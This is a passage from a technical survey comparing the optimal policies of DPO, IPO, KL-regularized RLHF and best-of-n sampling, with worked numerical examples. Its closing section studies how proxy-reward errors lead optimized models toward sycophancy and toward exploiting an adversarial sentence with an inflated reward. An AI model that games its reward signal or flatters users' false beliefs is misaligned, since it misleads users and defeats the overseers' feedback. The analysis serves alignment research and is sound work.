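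The controlled experiment in the original DPO paper also used one-sided labels. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. In every pair, the winner was the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored as more positive. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between winner and loser grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The trained policies nevertheless reached high reward at low KL divergence. A network trained for a limited time can stop well short of infinite gaps.

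Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), a different loss whose optimum stays finite. IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. This probability cannot exceed one, so the KL penalty always has some effect. In their example with two equally likely actions, one of which always wins, DPO chooses the winner 100% of the time. IPO chooses it 62% of the time with a penalty weight of 1 and 99% with a weight of 0.1.

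IPO is stable, but its optimal policy differs from π* because it uses win probabilities in place of rewards. In the four-response example, D beats a random draw from the reference policy 88% of the time and A does so 35% of the time, so a reward gap of 3 becomes a win-probability gap of 0.52. With a penalty weight of 1, IPO's optimal policy makes D about a sixth as likely as A, whereas π* makes D twice as likely as A. Lowering the weight would move IPO's policy further from the reference, but in general no single weight would reproduce π*, because win probabilities compress large reward gaps more than small ones.

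### When the optimal policy ranks the worse response first

A more recent objection comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means KL-regularized reinforcement learning on a reward learned from preferences). They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if π* gives the preferred response in every training pair a higher probability than the other one. In symbols, every pair must satisfy

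log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] > −[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] / β

The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favors the worse response and β is too large for the reward to reverse that preference. According to Yang and colleagues, the optimal RLHF policy then still favors the worse response, because that is the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They argue that DPO optimizes a different objective, since it keeps pushing the preferred response up relative to the reference policy.

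We can test the claim on D and A. The reference policy makes D a tenth as likely as A, so the left side of the condition is −2.30. The right side is −3 when β = 1, so the condition holds, but it rises to −1.5 when β = 2, and the condition fails. The optimal policy at β = 2 gives A 30.7%, B 30.4%, C 25.1% and D 13.8%, so it ranks A above D.

DPO nevertheless has the same optimum. D still wins 95.3% of its comparisons with A, because β does not affect how people choose. The loss is therefore lowest when the implicit reward gap is 3. With β = 2, the log-ratio of D to A must rise by 1.5, from −2.30 to −0.80. This makes D 0.45 times as likely as A, the same ratio as under π*.

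The disagreement comes from how Yang and colleagues treat the labels. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, they start from π*, make the preferred response slightly more likely relative to the other, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But their calculation includes only the loss from comparisons that the preferred response wins, so the proof assumes that it wins every time.

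For the D–A pair, including the missing comparisons reverses the result. If we widen the implicit reward gap from 3 to 4, the comparisons that D wins contribute 0.029 nats less to the average loss, so the policy would appear to improve if we counted only those. But the comparisons that A wins contribute 0.046 nats more, so the total loss rises by 0.017 nats, as it should when a policy moves away from the minimum.

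The calculation also doesn't depend on the ranking condition failing. It requires only that the implicit reward gap at π* equal the true reward gap, which it always does. With one-sided labels, the calculation would therefore show that π* is not the minimum even at β = 1, where D ranks above A. In the other half of their proof, where they argue that the methods agree when the condition holds, Yang and colleagues treat π* as the maximum-likelihood fit to Bradley-Terry preferences. This is correct for labels sampled with their natural noise, even when the ranking condition fails. Whether the optima agree therefore depends on the noise in the labels, not on how π* ranks the two responses.

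The appendix to their paper supports this reading. Yang and colleagues say there that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response π* ranks first, and they describe DPO's optimum as an infinite log-ratio, which is the result for one-sided labels. Later they write DPO's optimal log-ratio as the reference policy's log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β, which is the log-ratio under π*. When they prove that their modified method matches a constrained form of RLHF, they assume that labels are sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. To extend that result from pairs to whole policies, they also require connected comparisons. Their theorem is therefore best read as a version of the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had described, and it does not contradict the infinite-data equivalence.

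Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss can be misleading about the policy. The loss depends on how the odds between two responses have changed from the reference policy, not on which response is now more likely. Wills and colleagues add that both responses in a pair can become less likely while their odds move in the preferred direction. This happens at the optimum in the four-response example with β = 1. People prefer B to A 73% of the time, but B's probability falls from 30% to 24% and A's falls further, while C and D become more likely.

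*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows a similar limit for IPO. If the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough, even a policy with zero IPO loss ranks that response above the better one. For D and A, this happens at any penalty weight above 0.22.

Training can also slow down before the preferred response becomes the more likely one, because a pair counts for less in the DPO update as its implicit reward gap grows. If D is preferred to A and β = 2, the pair's weight starts at 50% and would fall to 1% by the time the two responses were equally likely. At β = 0.1, the default value that Rafailov and colleagues used, it would still be 44%. The slowdown is therefore worst when β is large or when the reference policy makes the worse response much more likely than the better one.

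Yang and colleagues trained models from deliberately misaligned reference policies, with corruption ratios of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They compared DPO with their constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that preferred responses must gain more probability relative to rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%, while CPO's were 28%, 27% and 24%.

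These results suggest that DPO is a poor choice when the reference policy is bad. They do not show that DPO misses the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, because the comparison did not include a model trained with that method, and CPO's margin gives CPO a different target. With the same reference policy and β, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning would also rank some worse responses first. Developers who want to prevent this can start from a better reference policy or lower β, and either change moves the optimum of both methods in the same way. In the example, any β below 1.30 ranks D above A.

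## What best-of-n sampling draws from

The distribution of best-of-n samples, like π*, is the reference policy reweighted towards high reward. The weights differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the gaps between them. For most rewards, the two distributions are therefore close but not equal.

### The exact distribution

Let F(y) be the reward quantile of a response y, the share of reference-policy responses that score no higher than y. Let F⁻(y) be the share that score strictly lower. The best of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the winner has exactly y's reward. If no two responses share a reward, this is the probability of returning y:

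π_n(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula. If several responses tie, the formula gives their combined probability. Choosing at random among tied winners keeps their relative odds the same as under the reference policy.

The table applies the formula to the four-response example, with n = 4.

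| Response | π_ref | Reward | F⁻ | F | Best-of-4 | π* (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.347 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.185 | 0.293 |

Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 1.71 and a KL divergence of 0.57 nats from the reference policy. The tilted policy has a slightly higher mean reward, 1.76, and a slightly smaller divergence, 0.53 nats. With β = 1, best-of-4 scores 1.15 on the KL-regularized objective, compared with the optimum of 1.23. The difference of 0.08 equals the KL divergence of best-of-4 from π*.

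Best-of-4 returns the worst response, A, and the best response, D, less often than π* does. It returns A only when all four draws are A, which happens 6% of the time, and D only when at least one draw is D, which happens 19% of the time. Raising D's reward from 3 to 300 would not change either number, but it would make π* return D almost always.

A real language model can write so many responses that each one usually has a tiny probability. F and F⁻ are then almost equal, and the formula simplifies to

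π_n(y | x) ≈ n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π_ref(y | x)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from this form and treats the rewards as continuous. Best-of-n sampling makes a response with the median reward n/2ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as under the reference model, which is half as likely for n = 4, and makes a response at the top of the reward distribution n times as likely.

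### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

In the continuous case, the quantile of a reference-policy response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantile u of the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹), so

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

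This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so reaching a large divergence takes a very large number of samples.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is an upper bound for every prompt, although many papers treated it as exact for language models. In the four-response example, the true value is 0.57, while the expression gives 0.64. The error can be much larger. If a prompt has two equally likely responses with different rewards, the expression keeps growing with n, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the better response is always returned.

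The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 0.002 nats. If the highest-reward response has probability ε, the error grows at least as fast as log(nε) once n is well above 1/ε. Beirami and colleagues found a visible error even at n of about 20 when they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, a question with few likely answers.

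Nobody can compute F exactly for a language model, so they also propose an estimator of the KL divergence that needs only n and the reference policy's probability of the returned response. In their numerical examples, it follows the true divergence closely. Gao and colleagues, among others, used the older formula to place best-of-n on plots of reward against KL. Because that formula is an upper bound, the plots can overstate the divergence at a given reward but cannot understate it.

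### The reward for which best-of-n is optimal

Best-of-n is the exact solution of a KL-regularized problem, but with a different reward. To see this, factor the difference of powers in the formula for π_n. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y) when there are no ties,

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹), where s = F⁻(y)/F(y)

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, compare this expression with π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). The two match if β = 1/(n − 1) and the reward is

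r_n(y) = log F(y) + [1/(n − 1)] log(1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹)

The first term is the log of the reward quantile. The second corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once, and it lies between 0 and log(n)/(n − 1). In the continuous case s equals 1 for every response, so the correction is constant and doesn't affect the optimum. Best-of-n then maximizes the average log quantile minus a KL penalty with weight 1/(n − 1), which shrinks as n grows.

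Almost any policy is optimal for some reward, since we can always use its own implicit reward. The result is informative because this particular reward is simple. It rises with the original reward, and it depends on the original reward only through the ranking. For the four responses and n = 4, it takes these values:

| Response | Original reward | Reward that best-of-4 optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.69 |
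| B | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 |
| D | 3 | 0.44 |

The original rewards are evenly spaced, but the new ones are bunched together at the top. Moving from A to B gains 0.74, while moving from C to D gains only 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n works more by avoiding bad responses than by seeking out the best ones. They conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than the original, both for this reason and because it does not depend on the original reward's scale. The conjecture is plausible for a response whose score is far too high, since an inflated score can at most move the response to the top of the ranking. The log-quantile reward offers no protection against a reward model that ranks responses wrongly.

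The equivalence also lets developers train a policy towards the best-of-n distribution, so that the trained model needs only one draw per query. They can estimate a response's quantile by sampling other responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher. Sessa and colleagues used 16 such samples per prompt in a summarization experiment and report that the correction term made little difference.

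### Win rate

Best-of-n comes close to the best possible policy if we judge policies by win rate, the chance that a policy's response has a higher reward than a fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. The n draws and the fresh response all come from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-n wins unless the fresh response has the highest reward, so its win rate is n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when responses can repeat. In the four-response example, the win rate of best-of-4 is 77.6%.

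Gui and colleagues ask which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses, so the answer is the usual tilted distribution with the quantile in place of the reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(c F(y))

where c depends on the KL budget. This is also the policy that IPO aims at when judges make no random errors and the reference policy supplies the rival responses. Gui and colleagues then compare its win rate with that of best-of-n. The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point, and it shrinks as n grows.

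The two policies are close because best-of-n weights a response with quantile F(y) by F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals exp((n − 1) log F(y)). Near the top of the ranking, log F is close to F − 1. For large n, nearly all the responses that best-of-n returns come from there, so tilting by the log quantile has nearly the same effect as tilting by the quantile.

Some selection rules have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues also study a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses reaches the threshold, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, this procedure wins 74% of comparisons, while best-of-4 wins 80%.

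A policy with a high win rate doesn't necessarily have a high mean reward. The table compares three policies for the four-response example, each 0.57 nats from the reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 77.6% |
| Tilted by reward (β = 0.97) | 0.138 | 0.232 | 0.326 | 0.305 | 1.80 | 76.7% |
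| Tilted by win probability | 0.082 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.213 | 1.75 | 77.8% |

Best-of-4 is within 0.2 percentage points of the highest possible win rate, but its mean reward is 0.08 below the highest possible. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds a similar difference between win rate and expected reward for methods that can only sample from the reference policy and score the samples. No such method can beat best-of-n on win rate by more than a logarithmic factor, but reaching the best performance on expected reward takes a more sophisticated algorithm than best-of-n.

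The choice between win rate and mean reward depends on whether the size of a reward difference is meaningful. Gui and colleagues favor win rate because they model preference judgments as showing only which response is better. Any increasing transformation of the reward would then fit the judgments equally well, and the mean reward would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, labelers disagree more often when two responses are close in quality, so the frequency of disagreement indicates the size of the gap. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is inappropriate for rewards with an absolute scale, where a large win should count for more than a small one.

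### When best-of-n matches the raw-reward optimum

The shortfall formula for π* shows how similar two policies must be if they earn similar rewards. Suppose a policy π is no further from the reference than π* is, and its mean reward is lower by ε. Its KL penalty is no larger than that of π*, so its objective is lower by at most ε. The shortfall equals β KL(π ‖ π*), which gives

KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ ε/β

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves this as a lemma. If both policies are equally far from the reference, the two sides are equal. In the last table, best-of-4 earns 0.084 less than the policy tilted by reward, and dividing this gap by β = 0.97 gives a divergence of 0.087 nats. When β is small, the same gap in reward allows a much larger divergence.

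For continuous rewards, we can also find out when the gap disappears completely. Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability by n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and π* multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. These agree for every response only if (n − 1) log F equals r/β plus a constant. F must therefore be an exponential function of the reward:

F = exp[(r − b) / (β(n − 1))] for r ≤ b, and F = 1 above b

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when independent draws always have different rewards. (The paper uses β for the quantity written 1/β here.) The condition requires rewards to have an upper bound b, and a reference response's shortfall from b to follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). Most responses would then have rewards close to b, with progressively fewer at lower rewards. If rewards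 meet this condition for one n, they meet it for every n once β is adjusted.

No model with a finite set of responses meets the condition exactly, since it can draw the same response twice. Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate the resulting divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy for d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the matching formula. For n of at least 4, it is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which gives 0.00002 nats when n = 10 and d = 100.

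Repeated rewards also allow a simple case, not covered by the theorem, in which best-of-n matches a tilted policy exactly. Suppose every response is either right or wrong, and the reference policy is right with probability p. Best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and two right answers keep their original odds relative to each other. A tilted policy also preserves these odds, so some β reproduces best-of-n exactly on that prompt. But p varies by prompt, and so does the required β. For n = 4, β is 0.37 when p = 0.5 and 0.71 when p = 0.01, so no single β reproduces best-of-4 on both prompts.

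Normally distributed rewards don't meet the condition. If their standard deviation under the reference policy is 1, tilting moves the whole distribution up by 1/β without changing its width, at a KL of 1/(2β²). The table shows how far apart the two policies can be at the same KL, with mean reward measured from the reference policy's average.

| n | KL from π_ref | Mean reward, best-of-n | Mean reward, tilted policy | Divergence of best-of-n from tilted policy |
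|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

Best-of-n gets 91% to 94% of the largest possible gain in reward, and the percentage rises with n, but so does the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy. The standard deviation of the tilted policy's rewards stays at 1, while that of best-of-n's rewards falls to 0.70 at n = 4 and 0.35 at n = 1,000. The tilted policy therefore returns more mediocre responses and more extremely high-scoring ones than best-of-n does.

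### What happens as responses get longer

A different argument for calling the methods equivalent considers very long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* studies a simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution. The reward of a response is the sum of fixed scores for its tokens. The number of draws grows exponentially with length, n = exp(mδ), so that best-of-n and the tilted policy share a KL budget of δ nats per token. Under these assumptions,

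KL(π_n ‖ π*) / m → 0 as m → ∞

The proof compares average rewards per token. The best of exp(mδ) draws reaches roughly the reward that a single draw would reach with probability exp(−mδ). By a standard result on rare events, a tilted policy reaches the same reward at a KL divergence of mδ nats from the reference policy. The best-of-n and tilted policies therefore have the same reward per token in the limit, and the lemma above then implies that their distributions are similar.

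The tilted policy and the best-of-n distribution remain different because, in the simplified model, the tilted policy still draws its tokens independently and best-of-n does not. In the paper's example, with two-token responses and n = 2, the best-scoring token appears in each position 33% of the time under best-of-2. It would fill both positions 11% of the time if they were independent, but it does so only 8% of the time.

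Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Their version assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for adjacent contexts. Repetition penalties can have this form, but a reward for the soundness of a whole argument generally does not.

Both theorems concern divergence per token, so the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length. They also require a great many draws. For a 500-token response, a budget of 0.02 nats per token requires exp(10), or about 22,000, draws, and 0.1 nats per token requires exp(50). If n stays at 64 as responses get longer, the KL budget for the entire response is at most log 64, or 4.2 nats. Any two policies that close to the reference look alike per token, even if they choose different responses.

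*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* provides more direct evidence from numerical checks. With randomly generated reference policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 possible responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. This agreement may partly reflect how the rewards were generated. Each reward in the paper is the log of a probability, and if the random probabilities came from rescaling uniform random numbers, their logs would have almost exactly the exponential shape for which the two policies coincide. The bell-curve example shows that other rewards can give larger divergences even with unlimited possible responses.

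### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

A small change to the selection step makes best-of-n converge to π* for any bounded reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n responses and then choosing one at random, with the chance of choosing response i proportional to exp(r_i/β), where β is the same as in the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. With n = 1, it is the reference policy. As n grows with β fixed, the n responses increasingly resemble the reference policy's distribution, so reweighting them by exp(r/β) gives π* in the limit. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) also prove this limit in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

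The error falls in proportion to 1/n. If π_{n,β} is the distribution that soft best-of-n draws from, then

KL(π* ‖ π_{n,β}) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by its mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is also at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that no faster rate is possible in general.

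In the four-response example with β = 1, CV² is 1.64, so the bound is 0.34 nats for n = 4 and 0.016 for n = 100. The exact distribution of soft selection for n = 4 is 25% A, 32% B, 29% C and 14% D. Its true divergence is 0.105 nats, well within the bound. Ordinary best-of-4 is slightly closer to π*, at 0.095 nats in the same direction. With so few draws, D is usually missing from the sample, and soft selection sometimes returns another response even when D is present. Soft selection has an advantage only with more draws.

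The required number of draws rises steeply as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.05 nats takes about 110,000 draws. At a practical n, soft best-of-n gives developers finer control because they can adjust β continuously, whereas ordinary best-of-n only lets them change n in whole numbers. In the paper's example with three responses, the reward from ordinary best-of-n is visibly below the best possible for its KL until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to the optimum at every n.

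Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random instead. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, add one, and return the best of that many responses. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the density of the returned reward u is

(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

The exponential factor is the same as in a tilted policy with β = 1/μ, and the other factor varies more slowly. Khalaf and colleagues compare Best-of-Poisson with the tilted policy that has the same mean reward. Numerically, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 nats larger than the tilted policy's. For ordinary best-of-n, the excess is about 0.02 nats at n = 2, 3 and 4.

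Best-of-Poisson assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed. Developers can replace any reward with its quantile, which is always uniform in the continuous case, so Khalaf and colleagues say that the assumption loses little generality. But this replacement changes the optimal policy. Best-of-Poisson then closely approximates the policy tilted by quantile, which has the highest win rate for its KL. It approximates π* for the original reward only if the original rewards were already spread out evenly. Soft best-of-n does not assume uniform rewards.

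### No response becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. A response that the reference policy produces with probability p appears among them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. So best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whatever its reward. In the four-response example, best-of-4 makes D 3.7 times as likely, while π* makes it 5.9 times as likely.

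The same argument applies to any category of responses. If one reference response in a million contains working instructions for some attack, at most 64 in a million best-of-64 responses do. This n-fold limit also holds for soft best-of-n and any other rule that picks one of n independent draws. For Best-of-Poisson, the average number of draws, μ + 1, replaces n. No rule that picks from four draws could reproduce π* at β = 1, since it would have to return D 29% of the time, which takes at least seven draws.

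Limiting the KL divergence does not cap how much more likely a response can become. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion draws, and scales down all other responses equally. That response is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 can have a larger divergence, up to 0.19 nats, without making any response more than twice as likely. We cannot bound the multiplier in π*, exp(r/β)/Z, without knowing the rewards. This difference matters when the proxy reward contains very large errors.

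### The KL divergence is about the same on every prompt

In the continuous case, reward quantiles are uniformly distributed for every prompt, so the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, is the same for all prompts. Gui and colleagues point out that the win rate is constant across prompts for the same reason.

With a fixed β, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference policy depends on how far apart the rewards are. For the four responses, with β = 1, it ranged from 0.12 to 1.65 nats. Best-of-4 diverges by 0.57 nats in every case because the ranking of the responses stays the same. It would diverge by just as much if the rewards differed by only a thousandth of a point, which might be only noise in the reward model, whereas the optimal policy would hardly move from the reference.

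The main exceptions are prompts with few likely responses and rewards with many ties. If the highest-reward response has a 90% probability under the reference policy, best-of-n moves at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, from that policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-4 moves 0.46 nats on a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, but only 0.03 nats on a prompt with a 1% success rate, because all four draws are wrong, and therefore tied, in 96% of cases.

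## Whether a shared target makes the methods equally safe

The three methods aim at nearly the same distribution, but best-of-n can still differ from the other two in safety, because two nearly equal distributions can produce rare outputs at very different rates. This difference does not depend on finite samples, optimization dynamics, off-policy data or approximation error. KL-regularized reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization would be equally safe if not for those four factors, but both could still be harmful.

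### The premises of the inference

The inference is valid for methods that meet four conditions:

- **Same reference policy.** Every method starts from the same model.
- **Same effective reward.** Every method optimizes the same reward, up to a constant for each prompt.
- **Same β.** Every method makes the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence on each prompt.
- **Exact optimization.** Every method produces exactly the policy that is optimal for its reward and β.

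Together, these conditions fix the probability of every response to every prompt, so any safety measure that depends only on outputs has the same value for every method. This includes the share of false statements and the chance of a dangerous answer in a million queries.

If two methods differ on such a measure, at least one condition must fail. Either a method misses its own optimum or the methods have different optima. The usual explanations cover only the first case, a failure of exact optimization. Optima can differ because a developer might apply best-of-n to a fine-tuned model but start DPO from an earlier checkpoint, which changes the reference policy. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation also in effect gives each prompt its own β, and the effective reward of best-of-n is roughly the log of the reward quantile, not the reward itself. More data or longer training would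 not remove any of these differences.

### The 2022 debate about filtering

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not seem worse than generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A commenter called davidad replied with a four-step argument that selecting among finished outputs, or filtering, is safer:

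1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters prefer an impressive but invented argument to "I don't know".
2. A model trained to predict Internet text learns correlations between features that raters look for, such as seeming well reasoned, and features they care about, such as being consistent with other information.
3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break these correlations in favor of whatever raters look for.
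4. Filtering preserves the correlations, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities that raters wanted.

Shlegeris agreed that feedback is biased and that pretraining captures such correlations, but was unsure that reinforcement learning and filtering treat them differently. With a KL penalty, training should end at π*, the original distribution multiplied by a factor that favors answers the overseer likes. As far as Shlegeris could tell, this does not generally cause worse problems than best-of-n does.

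The formulas for the two distributions support this reply, since both methods change only how often each reward occurs and preserve the relative odds of responses with equal rewards. Suppose 70% of the reference policy's answers with a reward of 8 are accurate. After exact tilting or best-of-n sampling, 70% of the answers with that reward are still accurate.

The two methods produce different mixtures of scores, however, and this can make either one better. Shlegeris later made a similar but narrower claim. Which method does worse at a given reward level depends on how the overseer's score and the true utility are jointly distributed, so without further assumptions about that distribution, there is no particular reason to expect reinforcement learning to be worse.

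To see how much depends on these assumptions, suppose that proxy rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-4 and the tilted policy with β = 0.97 then both have a mean proxy reward of 1.03, but the tilted policy's rewards are more spread out. The table gives the mean true reward for three possible relationships between a response's proxy reward r and its average true reward.

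| Average true reward at proxy reward r | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| r − r²/4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| r | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| r + r²/4 | 1.42 | 1.54 |

Best-of-4 returns fewer extreme scores than the tilted policy, so it does better when the true reward levels off and falls at high proxy rewards, and worse when the true reward climbs faster there.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give exact formulas for how each method changes any behavior. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. With covariances taken over the reference policy's responses, the change in the behavior's frequency is

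Tilted policy: Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Best-of-n, for continuous rewards: n Cov(g, Fⁿ⁻¹)

The two changes can go in opposite directions. Suppose that B is the only response in the four-response example that agrees with a user's false belief. The reference policy returns B 30% of the time. At a KL divergence of 0.57 nats, the tilted policy returns it 23% of the time, and best-of-4 returns it 35% of the time.

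### Can training break correlations that filtering keeps?

Erik Jenner gave an example of how reinforcement learning might break a correlation. Suppose that the proxy reward X and the true reward Y are normally distributed and positively correlated. If we draw 1,000 pairs and pick the one with the highest X, we will probably also get an unusually high Y. But training might raise the average X without changing Y. With means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, best-of-1,000 gives an average X of 3.24 and an average Y of 1.62. Shifting only X by the same amount leaves the average Y at 0.

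Exact optimization with a KL penalty rules out this outcome. The tilted policy with an average X of 3.24 also has an average Y of 1.62, and its divergence from the reference is 5.25 nats. The policy that shifts only X earns the same proxy reward at a divergence of 7.00 nats, so breaking the correlation incurs a larger penalty than keeping it. Jenner's example therefore concerns training that misses the optimum, and Jenner was unsure what kinds of changes training makes. Exact optimization also fails in Sam Marks's example of a model that can only mix three fixed submodules, because such a model cannot represent π*.

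The participants also disagreed about how strongly each method optimizes. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because people never filter strongly enough to match the ratings that a fine-tuned model receives. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that reinforcement learning often finds sentences that the original model would produce less than once in ten trillion draws. Nobody would run best-of-n with that many draws, but LawrenceC doubted that doing so would be clearly safe.

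davidad had thought that the KL penalty limited only the size of each training step. Learning that developers also penalize divergence from the original model made davidad feel only slightly better about the method. A tiny penalty gives no protection, while a huge one stops the model from responding to feedback at all. LawrenceC answered that filtering involves the same trade-off, because a developer must choose how high a proxy reward to demand.

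### One bad sentence with an enormous reward

LawrenceC accepted Shlegeris's first reply only for rewards without huge upward errors, and gave a counterexample. In it, a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences with rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, which then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being returned. LawrenceC thought it would be very tricky, and perhaps impossible, to find a KL penalty that improves the reward without making the model repeat the adversarial sentence.

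We can check this by assuming that all the sentences are equally likely under the reference policy. Best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which also happens about once in 10,000 queries. The KL divergence of best-of-100 from the reference policy is 3.62 nats. The table compares best-of-100 with tilted policies.

| Policy | KL from π_ref | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Mean reward of ordinary sentences |
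|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.0001% | 50.0 |
| Tilted, β = 21,700 | 0.0004 | 0.01% | 50.04 |
| Tilted, β = 10,000 | 0.19 | 2.1% | 50.08 |
| Tilted, β = 7,690 | 3.62 | 31% | 50.11 |
| Tilted, β = 5,000 | 13.8 | 99.8% | 50.17 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 0.01% | 99.0 |

At the same KL divergence as best-of-100, the tilted policy returns the adversarial sentence 31% of the time and barely improves the ordinary sentences it returns. No choice of β fixes this, because β must be around 100 or less to favor ordinary sentences with rewards near 100 over those with rewards near zero. At β = 100, tilting already multiplies the adversarial sentence's weight by exp(1,000), so the policy returns almost nothing else.

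The difference comes from the targets, not from imperfect training or sampling, because every policy in the table is an exact optimum. Best-of-100 uses only the ranking, in which the adversarial sentence is one place above the best ordinary sentence, however large its reward. Reinforcement learning on the log-quantile reward, with β = 1/99, would return the adversarial sentence as rarely as best-of-100 does.

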